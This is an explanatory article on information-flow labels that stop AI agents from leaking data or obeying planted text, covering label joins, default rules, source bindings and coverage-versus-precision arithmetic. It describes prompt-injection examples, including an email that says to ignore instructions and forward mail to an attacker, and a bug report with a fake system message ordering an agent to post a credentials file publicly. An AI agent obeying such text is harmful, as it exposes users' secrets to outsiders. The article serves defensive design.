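# Information-flow labels for AI agents that read files and email: coverage and precision

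## What a label is and how it stops an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a file, send a message or post a comment. Within one task, it may read private documents, read mail from strangers and write to people outside the company. It can therefore pass information to someone who should not have it, or act on text that an outsider planted. Information-flow control is a way to prevent both. A program labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted, and carries the label over to everything derived from that data. Before the agent acts, a program outside the model compares the labels with the action. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the technique a mathematical form for operating systems and compilers, and recent designs for agents still use that form.

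### The agent loop and its two risks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents run. An application sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model produces text, and the structure of the text shows whether it is an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. A request has no effect until the application runs the tool. The application then appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer.

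The model never accesses the mailbox directly, so the application can refuse any request it makes before running it. However, the model receives the conversation as a single string containing the user's instruction, the body of an email and the contents of a file. Nothing in that string reliably separates instructions from material that the agent should only read.

Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines as an agent obeying data that it was only meant to read. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker's address. In an example from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from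 hijacking your agent* (2026), an attacker files an ordinary-looking bug report in a public repository. The report ends with a line made to look like a system message, which claims that the user has authorised access to secrets and tells the agent to read a file of credentials and post the contents as a public comment.

An agent can disclose information to the wrong person even when there is no attacker. Costa and colleagues point out that models misinterpret what users want and make unnecessary tool calls even when every input is trustworthy. For example, an agent answering a coworker's question may quote a message that the coworker never received.

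Developers can tell the model to treat fetched text as data, or run a classifier that looks for attacks. These measures make attacks succeed less often, but Garby and colleagues describe them as an arms race in which attackers find a way around each new detector. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, argues that designers should treat the model as an operating system treats a process, as an untrusted component whose limits are enforced from outside. The paper concedes that outside controls require engineering effort and sacrifice some usefulness. It also accepts that more robust models can substantially reduce successful attacks, but objects to making the model's own judgement the only barrier.

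### Confidentiality, integrity and the join

The confidentiality part of a label specifies who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether an outsider could have influenced the content. In the simplest scheme, each part has two values, public or secret for confidentiality and trusted or untrusted for integrity, so there are four possible labels. The user's own instruction is normally trusted and public. A page from the open web is untrusted and public, while a record from a company database is trusted and secret. A text that draws on both the web page and the database record is untrusted and secret.

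That last case needs a rule for combining labels, called the join and written ⊔. For two-value labels the join takes the more restrictive value on each side: secret wins over public, and untrusted wins over trusted. So

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret).

The combined label is more restrictive than either input. Designs with more than two values follow the same principle. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer that agents run on, combines labels by taking the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity among the inputs. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, lists three confidentiality levels: public, private, and a top level for personal data and credentials.

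A ladder of levels suits an army better than an office. The sales forecast and the personnel files may both be private and yet have quite different audiences. A reader set deals with this by listing the people who may read the data. *A Theory of Information-Flow Labels* counts this among the familiar ways of writing a label. The join of two reader sets is their intersection. In the example that Costa and colleagues give, if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text derived from both:

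{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A smaller set is thus a more restrictive label, and a join can shrink the set but never enlarge it. An integrity label can instead list everyone who could have written to the data. The join of two such labels is their union, because anyone who could have altered either source could have influenced the result.

Denning explains why the join must behave this way. She calls the labels security classes and writes A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. She shows that, under a few mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound. The join is that least upper bound, the one class that lies above both and below every other class above both.

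She argues that the join must be an upper bound, at least as restrictive as each input. Otherwise the rules would contradict themselves, because a system could forbid copying *a* into *c* but permit storing *a* + *b* in *c*, which does the same thing when *b* = 0. The join must also be the least such bound. If *a* and *b* may each flow into *c* separately, combining them gives *c* no information it could not already receive, so forbidding the combination would serve no purpose. For reader sets, the intersection meets both requirements because it excludes exactly those who lack the right to read at least one of the sources.

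Denning shows that when labels form a lattice, any sequence of operations respects the flow rules if each operation does. A program can therefore check an agent's tool calls one at a time, without working out in advance everything the agent might do.

Denning also separates the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. An ordinary permission system decides whether Alex's agent may open a message in Alex's mailbox, but it doesn't control where the contents go afterward. Labels do that, and Denning concludes that a practical system needs both kinds of control.

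### Label, propagate, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about prototypes for GitHub Copilot and other agent software, divides the method into three steps and illustrates it with a mailbox. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see the figures early.

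The first step is to label each email with the set of people who may read it, here its sender and recipients. Priya's message has the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}.

The second step is to propagate the labels. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco. Because the draft may draw on either message, its label is the join of the two:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

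In the third step, the program checks the action before it happens. The agent requests the tool that sends mail, with Marco as the recipient. Marco is not in {Alex}, so the program either blocks the call or shows it to Alex for a decision.

Suppose instead that Priya had copied Marco on her email. Her message would then carry {Alex, Priya, Marco}, and the reply would carry

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}.

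Marco is allowed to read that, so the agent sends the reply without asking anyone. The draft's wording could be identical in both versions, and the only difference is who already had access to its sources.

The second step, labeling the draft, is difficult because the label depends on what the draft derives from, and the program cannot determine that by looking inside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem and says the only safe assumption for now is that every input may have affected the output. Designs therefore keep a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far in the run. In the basic version from Costa and colleagues, the system message and the user's request normally start the run as trusted and public, and the program joins in the label of each message as it arrives.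 The model's next output, including its choice of tool and the tool's arguments, takes the context label. Microsoft and GitHub have built an experimental version into Copilot's command-line agent, which updates its context label after every tool result.

The rule is deliberately coarse. *Agent libOS* never drops a label just because the model appears not to have used part of its context. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one request to the next, a summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity, so an attacker's text cannot gain trust by being summarised.

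This bluntness also blocks harmless replies. After Alex's agent has read the emails from Marco and Priya, even a reply to Marco about lunch carries the label {Alex}. So does a reply to Priya about her own figures, because she has no right to read what Marco wrote. The reply to Marco would have gone through if the agent had sent it before opening Priya's message. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls the spread of restrictive labels through a system "label creep."

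### What the program checks at a sink

A sink is a tool or channel through which data leaves or an effect occurs. A tool that sends mail is a sink, but so are some tools that appear only to read, such as web search, which reveals its query to the outside. A link in the agent's answer is also a sink, because opening it sends a request to the host it names. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels.

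Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for sinks. Under the confidentiality rule, a call may proceed only if everyone who will receive the outgoing text is in its reader set. The recipients may be the people an email is addressed to or the participants in a group chat, so the program sometimes has to look them up. In Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel, the program gets the channel's current members from the server and subtracts the permitted readers to find anyone to whom the message would reveal something new.

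The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if the request and all its arguments carry the trusted label. Once an outsider's email is in the context, the model's requests are untrusted, so the program refuses consequential calls even if the email contained no attack.

Each rule covers a gap left by the other. The confidentiality rule alone stops the agent from sending data to people outside the reader set, but injected text can still steer the agent in other ways. If only the integrity rule applies, the agent can send data outside its reader set as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. Costa and colleagues presume that the user intended such a disclosure. Microsoft's Teams policy requires a message to satisfy only one of the two rules. It allows the message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content, and otherwise it asks the user.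 In Alex's mailbox, that policy would hold back the reply to Marco only if at least one of the two emails counted as untrusted. Whether a colleague's mail counts as trusted therefore matters even when a leak involves no attacker.

The bug-report attack shows how the rules apply to an injection. Microsoft's documentation follows it through an agent built with Agent Framework, whose label checks implement FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues. The developer has restricted two of the agent's tools. The one that posts comments accepts nothing above the public level, and the one that writes files does not run in an untrusted context.

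The agent reads the bug report, which is labeled untrusted and public. The hidden instruction in the report causes the model to request the credentials file. The program allows this because reading the file discloses nothing. The file's contents are labeled trusted and private, and the context label becomes untrusted and private. When the model then tries to post the credentials as a comment, the program compares "private" with the tool's limit of "public" and refuses. If the hidden instruction had led the model to try to change a file in the repository, the program would have refused that too, because the context is untrusted. The developer configures whether a refusal stops the call or prompts the user for approval.

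The model was wrong at every stage of this attack, but its errors did not change the outcome because the comparison of labels is deterministic. The same label and the same request always produce the same decision, regardless of the wording of the bug report.

Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy, which means that secret data does not pass directly into places an adversary can observe. An adversary who watches which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something from the agent's decisions. The proof also excludes timing and the size of network packets. A stricter guarantee exists in theory, but Costa and colleagues judge it too restrictive to be useful because it would in effect forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

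The larger condition is that the labels are right. *Kairos* (2026), which checks an agent's actions where they cross the system's boundary, takes its starting labels from a policy that someone must write beforehand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the mechanism that propagates them among the components that everything else depends on being correct. It adds that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user wanted. Garby and colleagues say that a guarantee holds only where label propagation is tracked.

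If the software that connects the agent to Alex's mailbox wrongly marks Priya's preview as readable by the whole company, the check will allow the reply to Marco every time, whereas a model left to its own judgement might sometimes have held it back. The check will also block a canteen menu mislabelled as private every time, unless somebody approves its release. How well the method works in practice therefore depends largely on how programs assign the starting labels. They can apply a default rule when nothing more specific is known, tie a label to the source of the data, or scan the content itself.

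### Coverage and precision

A rule for assigning labels can err by leaving sensitive data unrestricted or by restricting harmless data. Each item falls into one of four cases, depending on whether its label restricts it and whether it needs restricting.

| | Sensitive: needs restricting | Harmless: does not need restricting |
|---|---|---|
| **Label restricts it** | a: caught | b: restricted without need |
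| **Label leaves it open** | c: missed | d: rightly open |

Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of sensitive data that the labels restrict, a / (a + c). Precision is the share of restricted data that is sensitive, a / (a + b). Sensitive data leaks when coverage is low, and low precision makes the agent stop or interrupt its user over data that anyone could have seen.

In an invented mailbox of 1,000 messages, 50 are sensitive. A rule restricts 200 messages, including 45 of the sensitive ones. Its coverage is 45/50, or 90 percent, and its precision is 45/200, or 22.5 percent. Restricting the entire mailbox would raise coverage to 100 percent but lower precision to 5 percent, so a coverage figure means little without a precision figure. The rule also restricts 155 of the 950 harmless messages. That is a false-positive rate of about 16 percent, which sounds tolerable, yet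 more than three quarters of the messages the rule restricts are harmless. When sensitive items are rare, a rule can easily have both a low false-positive rate and low precision, so it matters which error rate a developer quotes.

The same table works for integrity, where the data that needs restricting is anything an outsider could have written. When labels are reader sets, it is natural to count each pair of message and person separately, because a label may correctly exclude Marco but wrongly exclude Priya.

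None of these figures exactly measures the share of work that the checks block. A needless restriction on a message blocks nothing if the agent never tries to send anything based on that message, but a single restricted message can block many harmless actions later in the run once its restriction is in the context label.

Coverage is harder to observe than precision. Microsoft's documentation recommends that developers start with a dry run, in which the program propagates labels but blocks nothing, and read the log of actions it would have blocked until the rate of false positives is acceptable. Reviewers can use that log to judge which blocks would have been needless. But the log omits sensitive messages that carried an open label, because they passed the check. To count those, someone has to determine independently which data was sensitive.

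## Default rules for data that nobody has labelled

A program that maintains a context label joins in the label of each result the agent reads. If a result has no label and the program leaves the context label unchanged, the effect is the same as declaring the result trusted and public, because joining (trusted, public) to any label does not change it. Every such system therefore has a default rule, even if its developers never chose one.

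Unlabelled data is common because labelling takes work for each tool. Microsoft has released an experimental gateway program that sits between an agent and its tools and adds labels the tools don't supply. For each tool on a new server, a developer must describe the structure of the results, write a function that carries labels from the arguments to the results, and write or choose a policy. The label checks in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent cover selected tools from GitHub's own server, but no other servers yet.

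The user's own request also starts with a default label, trusted and public. Treating the request as trusted is usually safe, but treating it as public can expose confidential data. If Alex pastes Priya's sales figures into a request, the figures enter the run as public data, and the confidentiality check will not stop the agent from sending them to Marco.

### Permit, restrict or record the label as unknown

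A permissive default treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, while a restrictive default treats it as untrusted, private or both. On this data, a permissive default has zero coverage. A fully restrictive default has 100 percent coverage, and its precision is the share of the data that needed restricting.

A modest amount of unlabelled data can largely determine overall coverage and precision. Suppose that in the invented mailbox of 1,000 messages, 50 of them sensitive, specific rules correctly label 800 messages, including 40 of the sensitive ones. The other 200 have no label, and 10 of them are sensitive. A permissive default leaves those 200 unrestricted, so only the 40 messages labelled sensitive are restricted. Coverage is then 40/50, or 80 percent, and precision is 100 percent. A restrictive default restricts the 200 as well, for a total of 240, which raises coverage to 100 percent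 but lowers precision to 50/240, or about 21 percent.

The best default may differ between the two parts of a label, trust and privacy. Many tools fetch text from elsewhere, and outsiders can write much of it, so "untrusted" is often a correct guess. "Private" is a poorer guess for an agent that spends half its time reading public web pages and product manuals.

The company Archestra makes a gateway for agents' tools that, by default, treats a tool's result as sensitive or risky context for later decisions. This can confuse users. In one support thread, a user's agent created an issue on GitHub, but its final answer was that a policy had blocked the action. As the user understood it, the gateway had blocked only the result, after the tool had run. Most of Archestra's built-in tools bypass the policies because the company treats them as trusted, but the output of the tool that searches a customer's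 knowledge base is sensitive by default.

A system can instead record the label as unknown and postpone the decision until a check depends on it. This preserves information that a restrictive default loses. Once "private" has entered the context label, the program can no longer determine whether it came from a document that somebody marked private or from a tool that nobody labelled.

### How Agent Framework chooses a label

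Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework lists three ways for a result to get its label, in order of priority, and a configured default that applies when none of them does.

1. The tool attaches a label to each item it returns. A tool that reads GitHub issues can mark them all untrusted, because outsiders write them, and mark each one public or private to match its repository. A single call can return items with different labels.
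2. If the items carry no labels, the program uses the tool's `source_integrity` declaration. With this setting, the developer marks everything the tool returns as trusted or untrusted.
3. If the tool has no such declaration, its result takes the join of the labels of its inputs. This suits a tool that only transforms text, such as a summariser.
4. The configured default consists of two settings, `default_integrity` and `default_confidentiality`, which apply across the whole agent.

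The second way covers only integrity, and Microsoft documents no matching declaration for confidentiality. If a developer declares a mailbox tool's output untrusted, the part of the label that sets who may read the mail must still come from the individual items, the inputs or the default.

It is unclear which of the last two rules applies when. Microsoft describes both as applying to a result with no label of its own from a tool with no declaration. The natural reading is that the default applies when there are no labelled inputs to combine. But then, if a mail search's only argument were a word from Alex's request, the mail it returned would be labelled trusted and public, like the request, and the configured default would never apply. Microsoft's advice avoids this problem for integrity by telling developers to declare `source_integrity` on any tool that brings in data from elsewhere, and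 to rely on the inputs only for tools that transform data.

Microsoft has also described the default in two different ways. In its launch post of 20 May 2026, it told developers that a tool they forget to label is treated as trusted and public, and asked whether they would prefer an untrusted default. The documentation repeats most of the post's list of limitations but gives the default for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public. Microsoft seems to have adopted the stricter default after launch, although it does not describe this as a change.

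The documentation retains part of the earlier rule. An individual content item without a label still counts as trusted and public, which Microsoft calls the safe default for data that the developer controls. If a developer forgets to label the items in a list that a tool returns, both rules seem to apply. A developer can remove the ambiguity for a particular installation by setting both defaults explicitly, then calling a deliberately unlabelled tool and checking the resulting label.

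### What the documented default does with an unlabelled mailbox

Microsoft says that with a default label of untrusted and public, a tool that someone forgot to label "fails closed rather than open." This is true for integrity, but the default fails open for confidentiality.

Suppose that a developer connects a mailbox tool to Alex's agent and forgets to label its output. The agent reads Priya's preview of the quarterly sales, and the configured default supplies the label. The agent also has the two restricted tools from the bug-report example, one that writes files only in a trusted context and one that posts only public text. If the context was trusted and public before the agent read the mail, and the model reads the mail directly, the four possible defaults have these effects:

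| Default for the unlabelled mail | Writing a file | Posting the figures as a comment |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | allowed | allowed |
| untrusted, public | refused | allowed |
| trusted, private | allowed | refused |
| untrusted, private | refused | refused |

The second row is the documented default. An attacker who plants instructions in an email cannot use them to change a file, but the agent can publish Priya's figures. Treating the mail as untrusted does not prevent this, because the limit on the comment tool concerns only confidentiality.

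The developer could also make the comment tool refuse untrusted contexts. This would stop the disclosure, but without checking who may read the figures. The agent could not comment after reading any unlabelled result, including a page of public documentation. If somebody later marked the mailbox as trusted, perhaps because it contains only internal mail, the tool would no longer block the disclosure.

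The same gap would defeat the defence against the malicious bug report, which depends on the file-reading tool labelling its output private. If the developer omitted that label and the documented default applied, the credentials would count as public and pass the check against the comment tool's limit.

A strict integrity default limits the agent even before it reaches a sink. Unless a developer turns the feature off, Agent Framework keeps untrusted results out of the main model's context and shows it only a reference to them. To use the contents, the main model normally has to send a question to a quarantined model, a separate model without tools. Results from an in-house calendar tool that nobody labelled are therefore hidden like a stranger's email. Each time the agent checks the calendar, it needs a second model call and works from a summary. If the developer has not connected a quarantined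 model, those questions return only placeholder text.

Changing `default_confidentiality` to private closes the gap in the table. But then even a canteen menu from an unlabelled tool makes the context private, and the comment tool cannot run for the rest of the session unless somebody approves the call. Microsoft may have chosen the looser setting to avoid this, but it does not explain its choice.

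### Labels derived from tool annotations

Many tools come with a description of how they behave, so a program can often make a better guess than a single default for every tool. The specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent's application find and call tools on separate servers, defines four annotations that a server can attach to a tool. *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, an article from the software company Stacklok, describes them as hints about behaviour. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call ("idempotent"), and whether the tool reaches external systems ("open-world").

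These hints do not mention confidentiality or integrity, but Microsoft proposes three rules for inferring labels from what a client knows about a tool:

- Assume that every argument may flow into the result. If the agent passes a private paragraph to a translation tool, the translation is private too.
- Treat the results of open-world tools as untrusted. Web search is the obvious case.
- Treat the results of tools that require a login as private. The need for a login is not one of the four annotations, but an application that has to supply the credentials knows about it.

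The rules give Alex's mailbox a stricter label than the documented default in Agent Framework. The tool needs a login, so the mail is private. If the server's author left out the open-world annotation, the mail is also untrusted, because the specification, according to Stacklok, assumes that a tool with no annotations is open-world. The program then reaches (untrusted, private) even though nobody labelled the mailbox.

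The login rule often restricts too much. If an agent logs in to GitHub and reads an issue that anyone on the internet can see, the rule would label the text private and stop the agent from answering in public. GitHub's own server takes the label from the repository, so it would mark the same issue public. "Private" is also less precise than a reader set, so a policy based on it must either treat all colleagues alike or look up the readers some other way.

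In other cases the inferred label is too weak. A tool that reads files from the user's own disk may need no login and reach nothing outside the computer, so neither of the last two rules applies. The result then takes the label of the tool's only argument, the file path, which is normally trusted and public. If the model supplied the path in a public context, the credentials file from the bug-report attack would be labelled public. The inferred labels are safe only for tools that require a login to reach secrets, although Microsoft calls them safe. A developer who relies on them should label local file tools by hand.

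Another weakness is that the server's author supplies the annotations. An author might mark a mailbox tool as closed-world because it talks to only one mail server, even though strangers can write to the mailbox. The program would then treat their messages as trusted unless an argument to the tool call was untrusted. Costa and colleagues assume in their threat model that tool descriptions are trusted. A client that derives labels from annotations relies on the same assumption for every server it connects to.

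The annotations can also provide defaults for the checks at sinks. Microsoft suggests always allowing a read-only tool that reaches nothing external, and allowing a read-only open-world tool, such as web search, only when all its arguments are public. A destructive tool might always require the user's review. These examples don't cover tools that add something without destroying anything, such as a tool that sends mail. If such a tool has no annotations, it is treated as destructive under the specification's pessimistic default, and the user has to review the call. If the tool's author accurately marks it as non-destructive, this rule no longer requires review, so the developer needs an explicit policy for the tool.

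### Leaving the label unknown until a check needs it

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) take the third approach in *APPA* and avoid guessing labels when data arrives. APPA is a design for software that checks an agent's tool calls. It applies gradual typing, an idea from programming languages, to security labels. Gradual typing lets programmers leave parts of a program without type declarations, and the system checks those parts when the program runs. With APPA, a company can similarly start with unannotated tools and add annotations where sensitive sinks turn out to need them.

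A complete label in APPA consists of a reader set and a trust level. When a tool has no annotation, its result contributes "unknown" to the label. Kravchenko and colleagues deliberately give "unknown" no position on the scale between trusted and untrusted. A middle position would imply that the data deserves more trust than a stranger's email, and nobody has established that.

The program instead keeps a partial label with two components:

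(*L*, *U*)

Here *L* is the join of all the labels that the program knows, and *U* is the set of sources whose labels it does not know. To combine two partial labels, the program joins the known parts and takes the union of the unknown sources:

(*L*₁, *U*₁) ⊔ (*L*₂, *U*₂) = (*L*₁ ⊔ *L*₂, *U*₁ ∪ *U*₂).

Suppose Alex's agent has read Priya's email, whose label is {Alex, Priya}, and then a note from an unannotated notes tool. Leaving trust aside, the partial label is ({Alex, Priya}, {note}). The agent can keep reading and drafting. The system leaves the unknown part, {note}, as it is until the agent requests an action whose check depends on it, such as sending the draft to Priya.

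At that point the program looks for a cast, a registered procedure that turns an unknown label into a definite one. A cast might look up who can open the note, or it might run a classifier on the text. Each cast has a declared ceiling, the most permissive label it may return. If the cast returns a label more permissive than its ceiling, or if no suitable cast exists, the program refuses the call and reports that it could not establish the label.

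In the example, let the ceiling for notes be {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the members of their team. If the cast returns Alex and Priya as the people who can open the note, the draft's label becomes {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Priya} = {Alex, Priya}, and the agent may send the draft to Priya. If only Alex can open the note, the label shrinks to {Alex} and the program refuses. The program also refuses if the cast returns the whole company, because that exceeds the ceiling. No result from the cast would let the agent send the draft to Marco, because the label on Priya's email already excludes him.

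Kravchenko and colleagues state this behaviour as a "no-laundering" proposition. Laundering here means giving restricted data a more permissive label by passing it through some intermediate step. They order labels in the opposite direction from Denning and therefore call the combining operation a meet, but it is the same operation as the join. Write *A* ⊒ *B* when label *A* is at least as restrictive as label *B*, and let *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ be the ceilings of the casts that the program has used. The first part of the proposition is then

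*L*_final ⊒ *L* ⊔ *c*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *c*ₖ.

The proof does not depend on how well the casts perform. The program accepts a cast's answer only if the answer is at least as restrictive as the ceiling, and it adds the answer to the known label by a join, which can never relax that label.

The second part compares APPA with a system in which somebody has annotated every tool in advance. If a check passes with partial labels, it would also pass with complete annotations. This part requires an assumption that every cast is sound, meaning that it returns a label at least as restrictive as the one a complete annotation would have given. Let λᵢ be the label that a cast returns for source *i*, and λᵢ* the label from the complete annotation. Soundness means that λᵢ ⊒ λᵢ* for every source, and therefore

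*L* ⊔ λ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ λₖ ⊒ *L* ⊔ λ₁* ⊔ … ⊔ λₖ*.

A sink that accepts the more restrictive label on the left must also accept the one on the right.

As Kravchenko and colleagues point out in their proof, the ceilings cannot replace that assumption. Suppose that only Alex may read the note, but a faulty cast returns {Alex, Priya}. Both names are within the ceiling, so the program sends the draft to Priya, a disclosure that a complete annotation would have prevented. The ceiling still prevents a faulty cast from releasing the note outside the team. A tight ceiling therefore limits the damage from a bad cast, but one that includes the whole company would prevent only disclosures to outsiders.

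Without any casts, APPA refuses the same calls as a restrictive default when a check depends on unlabelled data. Its advantage is that the program keeps a record of which source lacks a label, so a cast can resolve that source or a developer can annotate the tool. This benefit depends on a reliable cast for each source, because one unresolved source is enough to stop a call. If the agent has read 20 unlabelled notes before it tries to send mail, the program has to resolve all 20.

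Postponing the decision does not help with a tool that reads and sends data in a single call. One of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tasks includes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. A program that labels data only when a result comes back would label the ledger after it had been sent. APPA therefore uses the tool's declaration of what it reads to compute, before the call, the label that the call would produce. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that this check is only as reliable as the declaration. A developer should annotate such tools before connecting them.

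There is little evidence so far about how well casts work in practice. Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on simulated office tasks and removed two of its other features to measure what each contributed, but they did not remove casts. Their experiments therefore do not show how often a cast returns the right label or how many needless refusals it prevents.

### Counting false blocks before enforcement

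A developer can use a dry run to see what a default would block before enforcing it. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, setting `enable_policy_enforcement` to false turns off blocking but keeps the labels and the log. The feature that hides untrusted results from the main model has its own setting, which must also be off for the agent to behave exactly as before. Otherwise, the main model will work from summaries during the test.

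Dry runs are most informative with a restrictive default, because they log only the calls that fail the check. If unlabelled data is private by default, the log includes the calls that sent it to a public sink, and a reviewer can judge each one.

Suppose a week's log contains 60 calls that only the private default would have blocked, and the reviewer finds sensitive text in six of them. A public default would have allowed those six disclosures. The other 54 are false blocks, so the precision of these blocks is 10 percent. If 45 of the false blocks come from one tool that returns public holiday dates, labelling that tool as public leaves nine false blocks and six justified ones, without weakening the default for anything else.

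The number of runs with at least one false block is a better estimate of how many tasks the default would disrupt than the number of log entries. The agent carries on after each call that enforcement would have stopped, so one unlabelled result early in a run can produce ten entries. With enforcement on, the first refusal might have ended the task or led the agent to try something else.

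## Labels tied to the source of a file or message

A source binding is a rule that labels data according to where it comes from. Marking the holiday-date tool as public is one example. A program chooses the label using a fact about the data's origin, such as a file's folder or an email's recipients. It never examines the text, so an attacker cannot change the label by rewording a message. If no binding matches, the default rule applies.

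A binding is only as good as the connection between the origin and the content. These are the main facts that a program can look up, with the usual reason that each one produces a wrong label:

| Binding | What the program looks up | Resulting label | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Folder, file name or extension | A confidentiality level | Somebody misfiles, renames or copies the file |
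| Repository visibility | Whether the repository is public or private | Public and untrusted, or private and trusted | A private repository contains outsiders' text |
| Access list | Who can open the file | A reader set | The folder is open to too many people, or the list has changed |
| Sender | The address and whether it is genuine | Trusted or untrusted | A known sender forwards a stranger's text |
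| Recipients | The sender and everyone addressed or copied | A reader set | The text is more or less sensitive than its circulation suggests |
| Tool | Which tool returned the data | One fixed label | The tool's results vary from call to call |

Most of these facts determine only one part of the label. An email's recipients show who has already seen the text but not whether an outsider wrote it, so a mailbox needs a second binding for integrity.

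### Repository visibility in GitHub's MCP server

Many agents read repositories and their issues through GitHub's MCP server. When an experimental setting is turned on, the server labels each result according to the repository's visibility. According to Microsoft, files and issues from a public repository are labeled public and untrusted, while those from a private repository are labeled private and trusted.

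pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the reference page for the code that defines these labels, explains the reasoning for files. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository through a pull request, a set of edits that the maintainers may accept, so its files may contain an outsider's text. In a private repository, only collaborators can add changes.

The code is stricter about issues than Microsoft's description. Version 1.0.5, from May 2026, always labels a list of issues untrusted, even in a private repository, because attackers may control what issues contain. This is safer for a company whose help desk copies customers' complaints into a private repository. Under the rule Microsoft describes, an instruction hidden in a complaint would enter the agent's context as trusted text.

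Files in private repositories can have the same problem. Developers often copy open-source libraries, including their documentation, into their own repositories. A collaborator added those files, as the rule assumes, but strangers wrote them. In a public repository, the rule is too strict with files that the maintainers wrote and reviewed themselves, because it gives them the same untrusted label as a stranger's bug report.

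The confidentiality label "private" means that only the repository's collaborators may read the data. The server sends just the label. According to pkg.go.dev, the client asks GitHub for the collaborators' names only when the agent is about to send data out, which avoids a lookup for data it only reads.

The same server also has a simpler check on authors, called lockdown mode (GitHub, 2025). When an agent works in a public repository, lockdown mode shows it only content from collaborators with push access, the right to change the repository directly. The server withholds all other content, so that content needs no label.

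### How guards grade content in GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub has a second design in its agentic workflows, which run agents on repository chores such as sorting new issues. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes its main component, the guard. A guard is a piece of code that understands one data source and labels what comes out of it. The guard for GitHub examines the arguments of each call and the metadata of the response, and gives every item a grade:

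| Grade | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository; everything in a private repository; trusted bots and named trusted users |
| unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| none | Everything else, including content from users with no history |

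A developer sets the lowest grade that the agent may see, and the software removes everything below that grade from each result. It always removes content from users on a block list.

The two designs label an accepted file in a public repository differently. The MCP server labels it untrusted because an outsider might have written it. The guard gives it the highest grade because a maintainer accepted it. The guard's grade is more useful to an agent that has to work on the code, but it is reliable only if the reviewer caught anything hostile in the file.

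Underneath the grades is a general scheme in which the agent and every resource carry two sets of tags. The secrecy set *S* records which restricted sources the data came from, with tags such as the name of a private repository. The integrity set *I* records how trustworthy it is. For an agent *a* and a resource *r*, the rules are:

Read: *S*ᵣ ⊆ *S*ₐ and *I*ᵣ ⊇ *I*ₐ

Write: *S*ᵣ ⊇ *S*ₐ and *I*ᵣ ⊆ *I*ₐ

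An agent can read a resource only if the agent holds all of the resource's secrecy tags and the resource has at least the integrity that the agent requires. The agent can write to a resource only if the resource carries all of the agent's secrecy tags and has no integrity tag that the agent lacks.

The grades are cumulative, so in simplified notation a merged item has the integrity set {unapproved, approved, merged} and an approved one has {unapproved, approved}. An agent whose minimum is {unapproved, approved} can read both items. It cannot read a contributor's comment with the set {unapproved}, because that set lacks the approved tag. The agent also cannot write to a resource that carries the merged tag.

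Suppose an agent carries the secrecy tag of a private payroll repository and tries to comment on a public issue, which has no secrecy tags. The write rule forbids the comment because it requires ∅ ⊇ {payroll}, which is false. However, GitHub Next says the workflows track secrecy but don't yet enforce it. The integrity filter would therefore let the agent publish payroll data, although other controls in the workflow might prevent this.

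A small program called a reference monitor compares the sets of tags, and the comparison does not depend on what the tags mean. So a company that connects a new source, such as the issue tracker Jira, needs a new guard but does not have to change the monitor.

Filtering limits what the agent can read rather than which tools it can use, because a filtered-out item never affects the context label. An agent that sorts bug reports is of little use if it cannot see reports from outsiders. GitHub suggests a minimum label of "unapproved" for that job, "merged" or "approved" for agents that change code, and "none" for spam detection.

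If a developer sets no minimum, GitHub applies "approved" to public repositories and no guard policy to private and internal ones. The guard already gives everything in a private repository at least the "approved" grade, so setting that minimum there would make little difference, and the help desk's copied complaints would pass.

Maintainers can correct individual grades. GitHub takes the first rule that applies:

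1. If the author is on the block list, exclude the item.
2. If the item carries a designated refusal marker, lower its grade to "none."
3. If the author is on the trusted list, raise the grade to at least "approved."
4. If the item carries a designated approval marker, raise the grade to at least "approved."
5. Otherwise, keep the original grade.

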